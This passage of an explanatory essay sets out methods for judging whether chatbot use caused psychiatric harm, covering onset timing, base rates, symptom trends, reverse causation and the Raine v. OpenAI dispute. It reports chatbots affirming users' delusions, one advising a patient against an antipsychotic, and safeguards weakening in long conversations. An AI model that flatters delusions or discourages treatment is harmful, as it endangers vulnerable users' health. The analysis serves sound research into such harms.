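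The most useful measurement for the argument is how fast psychotic symptoms themselves develop. *Associations between rural/urban status, duration of untreated psychosis and mode of onset* (Kaminska, Hodgekins and colleagues, 2024) draws on the clinical records of 155 people aged 14 to 35 who came to a service in the east of England with a first psychosis between 2013 and 2015. Symptoms had developed within a month in 35.5%, within six months in another 23.2%, and more slowly in 41.3%. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so it cannot have affected these figures. The figures also exclude mania and psychosis due to acute intoxication, both of which tend to develop fast.

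So relatives are wrong when they say that psychosis rarely begins within weeks, because roughly one case in three does. But the 35.5% isn't a substitute for the illustrative 30%, because Kaminska and colleagues measured how fast symptoms developed, using a one-month window. The likelihood ratio requires the share of cases not caused by the chatbot that begin within 14 days of intense chatbot use.

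An argument from speed is even weaker for mania. A systematic review, *Initial and relapse prodromes in adult patients with episodes of bipolar disorder*, found that early signs before a relapse into mania lasted between 7 and 30 days on average in most studies. Before a first mania, the average was 1.5 months in one study and 33 months in another, so the researchers were probably counting different things as early signs. In *Clinical characteristic of prodromal symptoms between bipolar I and II disorder*, about four in five Chinese patients reported early signs before their first episode of mania or its milder form, hypomania, and the rest recalled none. If someone with known bipolar disorder becomes manic ten days after starting to use a chatbot, that timing is therefore common for a relapse.

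Suicidal crises can develop faster still. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 studies that questioned people repeatedly in daily life, found that suicidal thoughts often rise or fall sharply within a few hours, as cited in *The Use of Mobile Assessments for Monitoring Mental Health in Youth*. Hopelessness and loneliness varied in a similar way. *Proximal Risk for Suicide* reports that these crises are typically brief. A crisis that begins two hours after a conversation with a chatbot has therefore developed no faster than many that begin without one. The short gap adds very little evidence that the chatbot caused the crisis, though what the chatbot wrote may be important evidence.

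### How many sudden cases chance would produce

A sudden onset that is rare for any one person will still happen often among the users of a popular product. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled 44 estimates of how often adults aged 18 to 64 develop a first psychotic disorder, and found a rate of 26.6 per 100,000 person-years (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). A person-year is one person followed for one year.

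Now suppose that 100 million people start using a chatbot and that it has no effect on psychosis. In their first 30 days they contribute 100 million × 30/365, or about 8.2 million, person-years. The expected number of first psychoses is

8.2 million × 26.6/100,000 ≈ 2,200.

About 1,000 of these would come in the first 14 days. The confidence interval gives about 1,800 to 2,600 cases over the full 30 days, but the real uncertainty is wider because the rates in individual studies ran from 6.3 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in one US study. Those rates would produce about 500 and 7,400 cases. The number also depends on age. One multinational study found a rate of 44.2 among people aged 18 to 24, which would produce about 3,600 cases.

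The calculation measures latency from first use. When latency is measured from the start of *intense* use, the right population is the people who become intense users. If they were 1% of the 100 million, about 22 would have a first psychosis by chance within 30 days of becoming intense users. That number would be too low if early illness pushes people into intense use. The rate is also based on when services identify people, which may be long after onset.

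For one person, the chance of a first psychosis in any given 30 days is about 1 in 46,000. To judge whether a case like Anna's is a coincidence, we have to compare that chance with the chance of a chatbot causing a first psychosis within 30 days, which may be just as low or lower. A lawyer who looked only at the first number might wrongly conclude that the odds against coincidence are 46,000 to 1. If chatbots caused 550 first psychoses in the first month among the 100 million new users, there would be one caused case for every four coincidental ones, and a randomly chosen case from that month would have a 20% chance of being caused by a chatbot.

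Chance alone could easily produce some sudden cases. To tell whether there were more than expected, someone would have to count all the first episodes of psychosis in a known group of users. If 100 million new users had 4,400 first episodes in their first month, twice the expected number, and early illness had not drawn people to the chatbot, the chatbot would have caused about half of those episodes. Investigators could use that proportion as the starting probability that the chatbot caused a particular user's psychosis, if it began in the same period.

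### What a collection of onset times can show

Drug safety researchers also look at how onset times are distributed across many reports. *Evaluation of anti-infective-related Clostridium difficile-associated colitis* explains that a harm unrelated to a drug should occur at a constant background rate after the first dose, whereas the rate of a harm the drug causes often changes over time.

Researchers commonly describe the pattern with a Weibull distribution. Its hazard, the rate at which people who are still well at time *t* develop the harm, is

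*h*(*t*) = (β/α)(*t*/α)<sup>β−1</sup>.

The scale parameter α stretches or shrinks the distribution in time, and the shape parameter β determines how the hazard changes over time. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* explains that the risk is highest just after the start of treatment if β is below 1, constant if β is near 1, and growing with continued treatment if β is above 1. With a β of 0.5, for example, the hazard on day 4 is half the hazard on day 1. The study fitted the curve only when dates were clearly recorded and there were at least 20 cases.

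Even with more than 20 cases, the answer can be unstable. *Immune checkpoint inhibitors and myocarditis–myositis–myasthenia gravis overlap* examined 53 reports of a rare combination of heart, muscle and nerve-to-muscle disease after cancer treatment. The estimated β was 0.65, which suggests a risk that is highest early and then falls. Leaving out the four reports with a latency of more than a year raised β to 1.39, which suggests a risk that grows over time.

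A deeper problem is that a database of reports contains only people who came to harm. *A multi-database pharmacovigilance study reveals distinctive immunosuppressive and opportunistic infection disproportionality signals* notes that these databases do not follow the patients who took the drug and stayed well. Calculating a true hazard requires knowing how many of those patients were still at risk on each day. Without that number, the curve shows the timing of reported cases, which can differ greatly from the timing of the risk.

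In *The Impact of Duration of Treatment on Reported Time-to-Onset*, Karimi, Star and colleagues (2013) used 4,139 reports from the World Health Organization's database to compare six drugs that people usually take for up to three weeks with six that people take for three months or more. For hepatitis, the typical reported latency was 7.5 days with the short treatments and 28 days with the long ones. For angioedema, a swelling under the skin that usually comes on fast, it was half a day and 8 days. A study that followed patients forward in time had found a median latency of 42 days for liver injury from drugs. Karimi and colleagues attribute the short latencies partly to which reactions get reported, because people are less likely to suspect a drug once they have stopped taking it.

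They also note that suggestive timing is a major reason people report a case, which would distort any collection of chatbot reports. Suppose that only 20% of psychoses in chatbot users begin within 14 days of intense use, but that families are four times as likely to report those cases as slower ones. Half the reports would then describe a sudden onset, and an assessor who relied on them would put 50% instead of 20% as the top number in a likelihood ratio.

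Slow cases are also missing because they take longer to come to light. *Time-to-Onset Analysis of Drug-Induced Long QT Syndrome* warns that analysts of such reports must allow for right truncation, the loss of cases that have not yet happened when data collection ends. Heavy chatbot use is recent, so the loss could be severe. In the English study by Kaminska and colleagues, people whose psychosis developed within a month reached the service after a median of 17 days. The median was more than 600 days for those whose psychosis took over six months to develop. Data collection that ends a year after a chatbot becomes popular will capture many of the fast cases but few of the slow ones.

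One partial remedy is to compare reports with other reports, which removes some of any bias the two sets share. Van Holle and Bauchau (2013), in *Signal detection on spontaneous reports of adverse events following immunisation*, tested a method for checking whether the onset times for one vaccine and one event differ from those expected from other vaccines and events. Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues (2019), in *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, compared the onset times for a drug with those for other drugs linked to the same reaction, using Dutch reports of reactions with a median latency of at least a week.

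Researchers could make a similar comparison for chatbots, between psychosis after the start of intense chatbot use and psychosis after the start of intense online gaming. A person who is sleeping badly and avoiding friends might take up either. If delusions clustered in the first two weeks of chatbot use but not of gaming, early illness would be a less convincing explanation. A β below 1 for chatbot use would not be enough without the gaming comparison, because people who turn to a chatbot as they fall ill would produce the same early peak.

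The existing data cannot support even the simple version of this work. Karimi and colleagues discarded every report that lacked an exact day for either date, and the Human Line Project's onset dates, which give only the month, would not meet that standard. A proper study would need the day each user's intense use began, defined by a threshold set in advance. It would also need the same information for users who stayed well, which only the providers have, and medical records showing who fell ill and when. Researchers could then calculate how the risk changes with each week of use and replace the 60% and the 30% with measured values.

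### When there was another sudden cause

Anna's relatives also claimed that nothing else happened in the ten days. This is the easiest part of the argument to check, but press accounts seldom help. Only 4 of the 71 articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation. Doctors' case reports are more informative, and several describe another possible cause that was as sudden as the chatbot use.

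*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department after seven days of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a mild fever and a fast pulse, her speech was pressured, she believed that she had special powers or importance, and she heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot. Its replies had assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings and, when she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, suggested that she had supernatural powers.

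The illness developed rapidly, but the latency was not short. The chat log began three months before she reached hospital, so about 12 weeks passed between the first message and the first symptoms. A shorter latency might be justified if her use increased sharply near the end of that period. She later recalled, "I would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it". Aquilina does not date those nights, but the time stamps in the log might show when they were.

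The chatbot was also only one of several possible triggers. Aquilina thinks the girl probably had a viral illness, though tests found no physical disease that explained her condition. She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, was under pressure at school, and had suffered romantic rejections. Her earlier anxiety and depression and a family history of mood disorder made her more vulnerable. About two months later she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. The diagnosis makes it more likely that she would have become manic at some point without the chatbot, but it doesn't show that this would have happened that week.

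As in Anna's case, the girl's lost sleep is part of the chatbot's effect only if the chatbot kept her awake, and the fever, the caffeine or the mania itself could have done so. There is better evidence that the chatbot influenced the *content* of her delusions, since the log contains talk of ancestors and supernatural powers, and she later heard ancestors and had delusions of grandeur. Aquilina concludes more broadly that chatbots may help trigger or prolong serious mental illness in combination with other risk factors.

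*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a case that raises the same question about sleep. A 41-year-old man called the police from a hotel because he thought that "unseen forces" were targeting him over his work with AI. His father said that he had hardly slept because he was working longer and longer hours with AI tools, which would make the lost sleep a result of the AI use. But the man was also taking cannabis, testosterone and growth hormone, and had previously had a drug-induced psychosis. The long hours may have worsened his symptoms, as Caldwell and Ho believe, but his history shows that he could become psychotic without them.

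*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports a case in which the order of events is clearer. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, some liquid psilocybin, a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers at a recreational event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study its link with AI. Meanwhile, he was having long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT, which told him "You're not crazy" and suggested that he might be "a prototype for what's next".

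The chat transcript begins after the drug use, so someone who saw only the transcript would find a very short latency, with an intense conversation followed by a full delusion and a hospital admission within about a week. The man had used AI for several years at home and at work without any recorded harm, so his first use of AI does not help explain the onset. He had also taken ketamine and psilocybin a few times a year without a psychiatric diagnosis, which complicates the comparison. That week differed in both the heavy mixture of drugs he took and the kind of conversation he had with the chatbot.

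An assessor cannot use timing alone to distinguish between two possible causes that began within days of each other, and needs other knowledge about them. Shah and Morrin judge the drugs to be the more likely cause, noting that heavy drug use, lost sleep and stress are each associated with mania and psychosis independently of any chatbot. They call any contribution from the chatbot to the man's condition speculative.

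If another possible cause acts quickly, a sudden onset can even count against the chatbot. Suppose, again for illustration, that 90% of manias brought on by such a mixture of drugs would begin within 14 days of the intense chatbot use that accompanied it. If the figure for manias caused by the chatbot is 60%, as before, the ratio is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and odds of 1 to 4 that the chatbot was the cause fall to 1 to 6. This calculation treats the drugs and the chatbot as alternatives, although the mania may have needed both.

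The chatbot is more strongly linked to a different event in the same case. In the emergency department, the man refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, and said that advice from a chatbot had influenced him. The transcript shows that ChatGPT had discouraged him from taking it. The delay was short, the advice matched the action, and the man connected the two. But he might have refused without the advice. He accepted olanzapine on admission, but during a later hospital stay, after doctors had restricted his chatbot use, he stopped taking it against medical advice.

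## Comparing the course before and after use began

Ben had been declining for a year before he first used a chatbot, so the chatbot cannot have started his decline. To judge whether it made him worse, an assessor has to compare how fast he declined before and after he began using it. Nobody was measuring his symptoms, but his university kept attendance records. Suppose his attendance fell from 90% to 60% in the year before he used the chatbot, or 2.5 percentage points a month, and from 60% to 20% in the next four months, or 10 points a month.

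Attendance is a crude measure of illness, since students miss classes for many reasons. But the university recorded it at the time, both before and after the exposure, which makes it more useful for this comparison than a thorough psychiatric assessment that begins on the day of admission.

### Five shapes

A graph of severity can take five main shapes after use begins.

| Shape | Severity after use begins | Likely role of the chatbot, if it was a cause |
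|---|---|---|
| Step | Jumps within days and stays at the new level | Started or hastened the harm if the person was well before, worsened it if not |
| Steeper slope | Rises faster than before, at a steady rate | Worsened the harm a little more each week |
| Accelerating curve | Rises faster and faster, with no clear turning point | Worsened the harm, perhaps because illness and use increased each other |
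| Temporary spike | Rises, then returns to the old path | Set off an episode without changing the longer course |
| No change | Continues on the old path | Coloured the harm at most |

Another event in the same week, such as a bereavement, could produce any of these shapes without the chatbot.

In a lawsuit reported by Fortune (2025), Alan Brooks, a 48-year-old from Ontario, claims that ChatGPT worked as a "resource tool" for more than two years, then changed without warning and drew him into delusions, although he had no earlier mental illness. If he is right, ordinary use is unlikely to have been the cause, because it did him no harm for two years. An assessor should then look for what changed, which could be the model, the kind of conversation or something else in his life.

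An unchanged slope is evidence against the chatbot having caused harm only if the old trend would have continued without it. If Ben's decline would have levelled off that spring but the chatbot kept it going, his graph would show a straight line even though the chatbot had harmed him.

### One person's weekly scores

David, 37, is a fourth invented case. He sees a therapist about suspicious thoughts and fills in the same questionnaire every week, where higher scores are worse. His score starts at 10 and rises by 0.2 a week for 12 weeks, to 12.4. Then he begins talking to a chatbot for most of every night, and the score rises by 0.9 a week for 8 weeks, to 19.6. If the old trend had continued, his score after those 20 weeks would have been only 14.0 (10 + 20 × 0.2).

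A general formula for such a course is

score in week *t* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *d*(*t* − 12)*D*,

where *D* is 0 up to week 12 and 1 afterwards. The starting score is *a*, the old slope is *b*, any sudden jump is *c*, and the change in slope is *d*. For David, *a* is 10, *b* is 0.2, *c* is 0 and *d* is 0.7. The extra 0.7 a week over 8 weeks accounts for the 5.6 points by which he exceeds the old trend.

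David is 5.6 points worse than expected. He also passes 14 points shortly before week 14, about six weeks earlier than he would have on the old trend. If his therapist would send him to hospital at a score of 14, whatever steepened the slope also hastened his admission by about six weeks.

Real scores scatter around a trend. Suppose that David's do so with a standard deviation of one point. A straight line through the 13 scores from weeks 0 to 12 then predicts a score between 10.8 and 17.2 in week 20, with 95% confidence, and 19.6 is clearly outside that range. With only the five scores from weeks 8 to 12, the range would be 3.3 to 24.7, which includes 19.6. Both ranges assume that each week's scatter is independent of the last, but bad weeks often follow bad weeks, so the true ranges are probably wider.

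Most incident reports contain fewer than five measurements from before the exposure. An assessor who has only two remembered impressions, such as "fine at Christmas" and "a bit odd in March", can draw a trend line through them but can't tell how reliable it is.

### A smooth curve that fits nearly as well

Even a clear departure from the old trend does not prove that anything happened in week 12. Suppose that the chatbot had no effect on David and that his illness was speeding up by itself, following the curve

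score in week *t* = 9.5 + 0.65 × 2<sup>*t*/5</sup>.

One part of the score stays at 9.5, while the other starts at 0.65 and doubles every five weeks.

| Week | David's score | Old trend | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| 16 | 16.0 | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 19.6 | 14.0 | 19.9 |

The curve never differs from David's scores by more than 0.54 points, and the typical difference is under 0.3. If his scores vary by a point from week to week, 21 weekly scores are too few to tell reliably whether his illness changed pace in week 12 or had been accelerating all along. An assessor who knows when the heavy use began will look for a bend at that date and find one.

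Daily ratings from before week 12 would be the most useful data for separating the two explanations, because the smooth curve was already getting steeper then. It rises by about 0.12 a week in the first four weeks and by 0.37 a week between weeks 8 and 12, whereas David's slope is 0.2 throughout. Later scores would also help, because by week 24 the smooth curve reaches 27.6, while a steady rise of 0.9 a week gives 23.2. But by then someone has probably started treating him, which would change the course again.

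The assessor could also give the scores to a colleague who doesn't know when the heavy use began, and ask at which week a bend fits best. If the colleague picks week 12, that is better evidence than the assessor finding a bend where they expected one. Records of an earlier episode would show whether David's illness has accelerated like this before, without a chatbot.

A real bend in week 12 would still not show what caused it, since David might have lost his job in week 11.

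### When illness drives the use

David may have turned to the chatbot because his suspicions were already keeping him awake, which would be reverse causation. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) points out that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated and lonely, which makes frequent or lengthy chatbot use more likely.

People without any illness also seek out chatbots because they feel worse than usual, and the condition determines whether this makes the chatbot look helpful or harmful. Loneliness comes and goes, so someone who opens a companion app on the loneliest day of the year will probably feel less lonely a month later whatever the app does, which makes the app look helpful. A chatbot can look harmful even if it had no effect when someone starts using it partway through a developing psychosis, because psychosis tends to get worse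 without treatment and the person will probably be more ill a month later.

As with Anna, the best check is whether David was sleeping and answering friends as usual until his heavy use began. Even if his illness came first, the chatbot may still have contributed, because illness can increase use and use can then worsen the illness.

### What studies of loneliness show about direction

Researchers have best tracked the direction of influence between chatbot use and harm in the case of loneliness. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four Western countries over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia took part in four surveys, four months apart.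 Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots socially over the previous four months, such as for regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. At any one survey, 26% to 30% had done so.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about feeling emotionally isolated and with a broader measure of social connection. People who felt more isolated at one survey tended to report more social chatbot use at the next, and people whose chatbot use had increased tended to report more isolation afterwards. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater chatbot use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection.

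Both measures therefore support the idea that loneliness leads people to chatbots, but only one supports the idea that chatbots make people lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so she would expect chatbots to change it less. Her explanation is plausible, but she and Folk call their analyses exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

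The surveys also asked about major events such as a move, a breakup or the birth of a child. None of these was associated with a later increase in chatbot use, which makes them less likely to explain the link with isolation. But the surveys were four months apart, so someone who became isolated in February and turned to a chatbot in March would report both in the same survey, and nobody could tell from the answers which came first. Only 979 people completed all four surveys, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

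Experiments avoid reverse causation by assigning activities at random, so people's loneliness doesn't affect which activity they do. In an experiment described in the same article, Dunn and her colleagues randomly assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. These results aren't evidence that chatbots make people lonelier.

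*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people. They were assigned to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. However, everyone in these conditions used a chatbot, so the experiment could not show the effect of using one compared with not using one.

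Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies from OpenAI and MIT in which heavy use was associated with more loneliness, isolation and dependence, mainly because of a small group of very isolated participants. That pattern would appear if loneliness and isolation led people to use chatbots more, or if chatbots harmed only people who were already isolated.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) tried to get closer to a counterfactual using Reddit posts. The researchers matched users of companion chatbots with similar people, then calculated

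(users' change from before to after) − (comparison group's change over the same period).

Subtracting the comparison group's change removes any trend that both groups share. After people started using companion chatbots, they wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts relative to the comparison group, but they also expressed more emotion and focused more on relationships. Some may simply have become more willing to write about distress. The matching also cannot correct for something that leaves no trace on Reddit, such as a private crisis in the week someone downloaded the app.

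Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, and weaker evidence that chatbots then make some of them lonelier. An assessor cannot apply these findings to psychosis, because it is far rarer than loneliness and can develop entirely between two surveys four months apart.

### The objection that harm builds gradually

If chatbots usually cause harm gradually, an assessor who looks for a sudden change will wrongly clear them in most of the cases they caused. This is the main objection to using suddenness as a sign of cause. It follows from *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint by Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and four co-authors, which describes users drifting into crisis over days or weeks. The viewpoint adds that a person can deteriorate without receiving a single overtly unsafe reply, as they use the chatbot compulsively,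 sleep badly, withdraw from other people and pay less and less attention to anything else.

They support this partly with evidence that chatbots behave worse in long conversations. In a journalist's widely reported 2023 conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the disturbing replies came late, and Microsoft then temporarily limited session length. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in longer conversations. In OpenAI's own 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation went on, while the October version remained more stable.

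This evidence makes gradual harm plausible, but it concerns how software behaves. The paper's account of how harm develops in people draws on clinicians' experience and publicly reported cases, and includes no repeated measurements of anyone's symptoms.

The disagreement is also partly about timescale. An assessor with a 14-day window would call Anna's ten-day onset sudden, whereas the viewpoint would treat it as a drift over days. A gradual process can also include sudden changes. The viewpoint mentions psychotherapy research in which patients often change suddenly within or between sessions.

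Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of psychoses caused by chatbots show a clear step and that 20% of other psychoses in chatbot users do. A step has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The absence of a step has a ratio of 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88, which would lower a 20% probability that the chatbot was the cause to 18%. If the claim about gradual harm is right, the absence of a step is very weak evidence that the chatbot was not the cause.

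They propose replacing such guesses with measurements, because they think no one can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. After a short conversation, researchers would ask people how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. The researchers would then follow each person's sleep and behaviour. Repeating the questions over weeks would produce records like David's, but with points hours apart.

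### A model of mutual influence

An accelerating course could come from a loop in which the user voices a strange belief, the chatbot endorses it, the user becomes more convinced, and so on. Dohnány and colleagues call this bidirectional belief amplification. They tested it in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing a user and another playing the chatbot. They varied how paranoid the simulated user was at the start and gave the chatbot one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia in each speaker increased paranoia in the other. This shows the loop can occur between two language models, which may be much easier or harder to sway than people.

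Mehta and colleagues looked for the loop in real conversations between their 19 users and chatbots. Using a language model to classify each message, they found that 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' were labelled as endorsing a delusion.

The statistical model includes four kinds of influence: chatbot on user, user on chatbot, and each speaker on their own later messages. For a user's message, it calculates

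log-odds of a delusional message = α + β<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The baseline is α, *z*<sub>1</sub> is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and *z*<sub>2</sub> is that of the user's own. The β values determine how strongly each influence counts. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. Each earlier delusional message adds to *z* an amount that shrinks as

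*e*<sup>−λ*n*</sup>,

where *n* is the number of turns that the influenced speaker has taken since. A larger λ means faster fading, and the influence halves every ln 2/λ turns. If new delusional messages arrive before the old influence has faded, the total builds up.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average addition to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
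| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Including the chatbot's influence on the user improved the model's fit, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three extra parameters. With so many messages, even a modest influence would produce a huge statistic, so the table is a better guide to the size of the influence. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages added 0.38 to the log-odds that the user's next message would be delusional, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

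Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, which tended to mirror them immediately. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, adding 1.09 to the log-odds (roughly tripling the odds), and it stayed high for long stretches of conversation. So a user would typically introduce a delusion, and the chatbot would keep returning to it long after the user's message had lost its effect, influencing the user again each time.

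If that is how the harm develops, an assessor should expect it to build during long conversations, without a sudden increase on the day of first use. But the model measures turns of conversation, not days or the severity of illness. All 19 people had serious delusional episodes and gave their logs to a study of chatbot harm, so there was no comparison group of people who had similar conversations and stayed well. The model also leaves out replies in which the chatbot challenged a delusion.

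Errors in the labels could create some of the apparent influence. The language model missed about a fifth of the user messages that most human raters considered delusional, and the statistical model treats every label as correct. Because chatbots mirror users closely, a delusional reply is often a sign that the user's previous message was delusional, even when that message wasn't labeled delusional. The reply would then help predict the user's next message even if the user had ignored the reply. Nobody has calculated how much of the 0.38 this could explain.

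### What a slow course can rule out

A slow course can rule out some claims, such as the claim that the chatbot started Ben's decline. If daily records show steady worsening through the week when a chatbot sent an alarming reply, that reply did not cause a large, immediate jump.

A slow course does not rule out that the chatbot made an existing illness worse or brought a crisis forward, which is what the Vanderbilt raters most often thought had happened. David's course was slow throughout, and the chatbot may still account for 5.6 points of it. A slow rise can also end in a sudden event, because a person who gets a little worse each week will eventually need a hospital. The sudden admission is then weak evidence of how the illness developed.

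If the slope stays the same after use begins, the assessor can rule out only effects large enough to detect. With 13 earlier scores and one point of scatter, David's score in week 20 could have been three points above the old trend and still within the expected range. Similarly, a small study that reports "no change" may have been unable to detect a change that mattered.

A slow course is also weak evidence that something other than the chatbot was the cause. Among the English patients who fell ill before ChatGPT existed, 41.3% had developed psychosis over more than six months. No one knows the share among people whom chatbots make ill, but if it is similar, a slow course does not favour either explanation.

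### The disputed course in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, and the two sides disagree more about the course of his illness than about when it began. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, written for the parents, he began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about anxiety and suicidal thoughts by late autumn. The firm alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring recorded an unmistakable escalation. A press summary of the complaint, *OpenAI Deliberately Removed Suicide Prevention Safeguards Twice Before Teen's Death* (2025), adds figures on his total use.

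| Alleged measure | December 2024 | January 2025 | March 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm, per week | 2–3 | – | – | over 20 |
| Time on ChatGPT, per day | under 1 hour | – | 3.7 hours | – |
| Chats per day | – | a few dozen | 200 | 300 |
| Share containing self-harm language | – | 1.6% | 11% | 17% |

The number of flagged messages rose seven- to tenfold, but his total use was rising steeply too. A weekly count is the product of two things:

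flagged messages = all messages × share of messages flagged.

If a person's state of mind stays the same while they type four times as much, the count of flagged messages will quadruple. If Adam used ChatGPT for an hour a day in December, and his April use matched the 3.7 hours a day of March, his flagged messages rose from about 0.36 to 0.77 per hour, roughly double. If he used it for only half an hour a day in December, the rate hardly changed.

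The share of chats containing self-harm language is a better measure for this purpose, and it rose tenfold, but it is hard to reconcile with the number of flagged messages. In April, 17% of 300 chats would be 51 a day, or about 360 a week, compared with "over 20" flagged. The firm counts only 377 flagged messages for the entire period, and the system gave fewer than half of those a probability above 50%. The two measures must use very different criteria, and an expert would need to know both sets of criteria before estimating a trend from either measure.

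Even a reliable share would measure only indirectly how suicidal Adam was. It would rise if he took his homework elsewhere and kept ChatGPT for his worst moments, or if he came to trust it with thoughts he had long had. ChatGPT's replies can also raise it. The firm says ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did.

Dividing by total use can also hide harm. Spending nearly four hours a day with a chatbot, often past two in the morning, was the exposure and may also have been a symptom. An assessor should plot total use, the count and the share separately, and compare all three with evidence from outside the log, such as sleep, school attendance and messages to friends.

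The parents also link the steep rise to 12 February 2025, when OpenAI revised its guidelines on how ChatGPT should handle self-harm. Their law firm says that Adam's use "skyrocketed" afterwards. Figures for January, March and April cannot show whether the rise began before or after that date. According to the firm itself, troubling conversations about suicide were under way by January.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI says Adam told the chatbot that he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, "for several years before he ever used ChatGPT". OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

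The parents' complaint supports the point about earlier risk by quoting an April 2025 message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal "since I was like 11". If he remembered correctly, ChatGPT did not start his suicidal thoughts, though it may have worsened them or hastened his death. OpenAI can argue that a long-standing risk eventually led to his death, as such risks sometimes do. The parents can reply that he lived with these thoughts for about five years and died seven months after he began using ChatGPT regularly. He had also told the chatbot that his grandmother and his dog had recently died, so his use of ChatGPT was not the only recent change in his life.

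To choose between these accounts, an assessor would need to know how severe his suicidal thoughts were in the months before September 2024 and whether they were already getting worse. The chat log cannot show this directly because it does not cover the time before his regular use began. School and medical records, messages to friends and his family's recollections might show it. The public also cannot check how his suicidal thoughts changed after regular use began. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the company has given the court the full transcripts under seal. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that in December 2026 families were still pursuing their claims against the company in San Francisco.

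## What happens when use stops and resumes

Suppose in week 20 of David's decline the chatbot's provider suspends his account by mistake, and he does not open another. Over the next three weeks his score falls from 19.6 to 14.8, close to the 14.6 his old trend would have reached. The provider then restores the account. David goes back to talking to the chatbot for most of every night, and three weeks later he scores 19.2.

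Drug assessors would call the fall a positive dechallenge and the rise a positive rechallenge. The FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, asks on its voluntary reporting form whether the event abated after the patient stopped the product or reduced the dose, and whether it reappeared after reintroduction. The agency calls both answers "particularly useful". Dechallenge and rechallenge compare David with himself, so his genes, upbringing and earlier illnesses cannot by themselves explain why he got better and then worse.

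### Positive, negative or uninterpretable

| | Positive | Negative | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dechallenge | The harm lessens within a set time after use stops | The harm continues past that time | Treatment began as use stopped, use never fully stopped, or nobody followed the person for long enough |
| Rechallenge | The harm had lessened and returns within a set time after use resumes | The same kind of use resumes for long enough, and the harm stays away | The harm had never lessened, other possible causes returned too, or the new use was very different |

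Assessors should decide in advance how large a change must be to count. *Rechallenge after anti-tuberculosis drug-induced liver injury in a high HIV prevalence cohort* counted a rechallenge as positive only if one of two blood markers of liver injury doubled. A panel of four specialists then decided which drug, if any, was most likely responsible. For David, the threshold might be a change of three points within three weeks.

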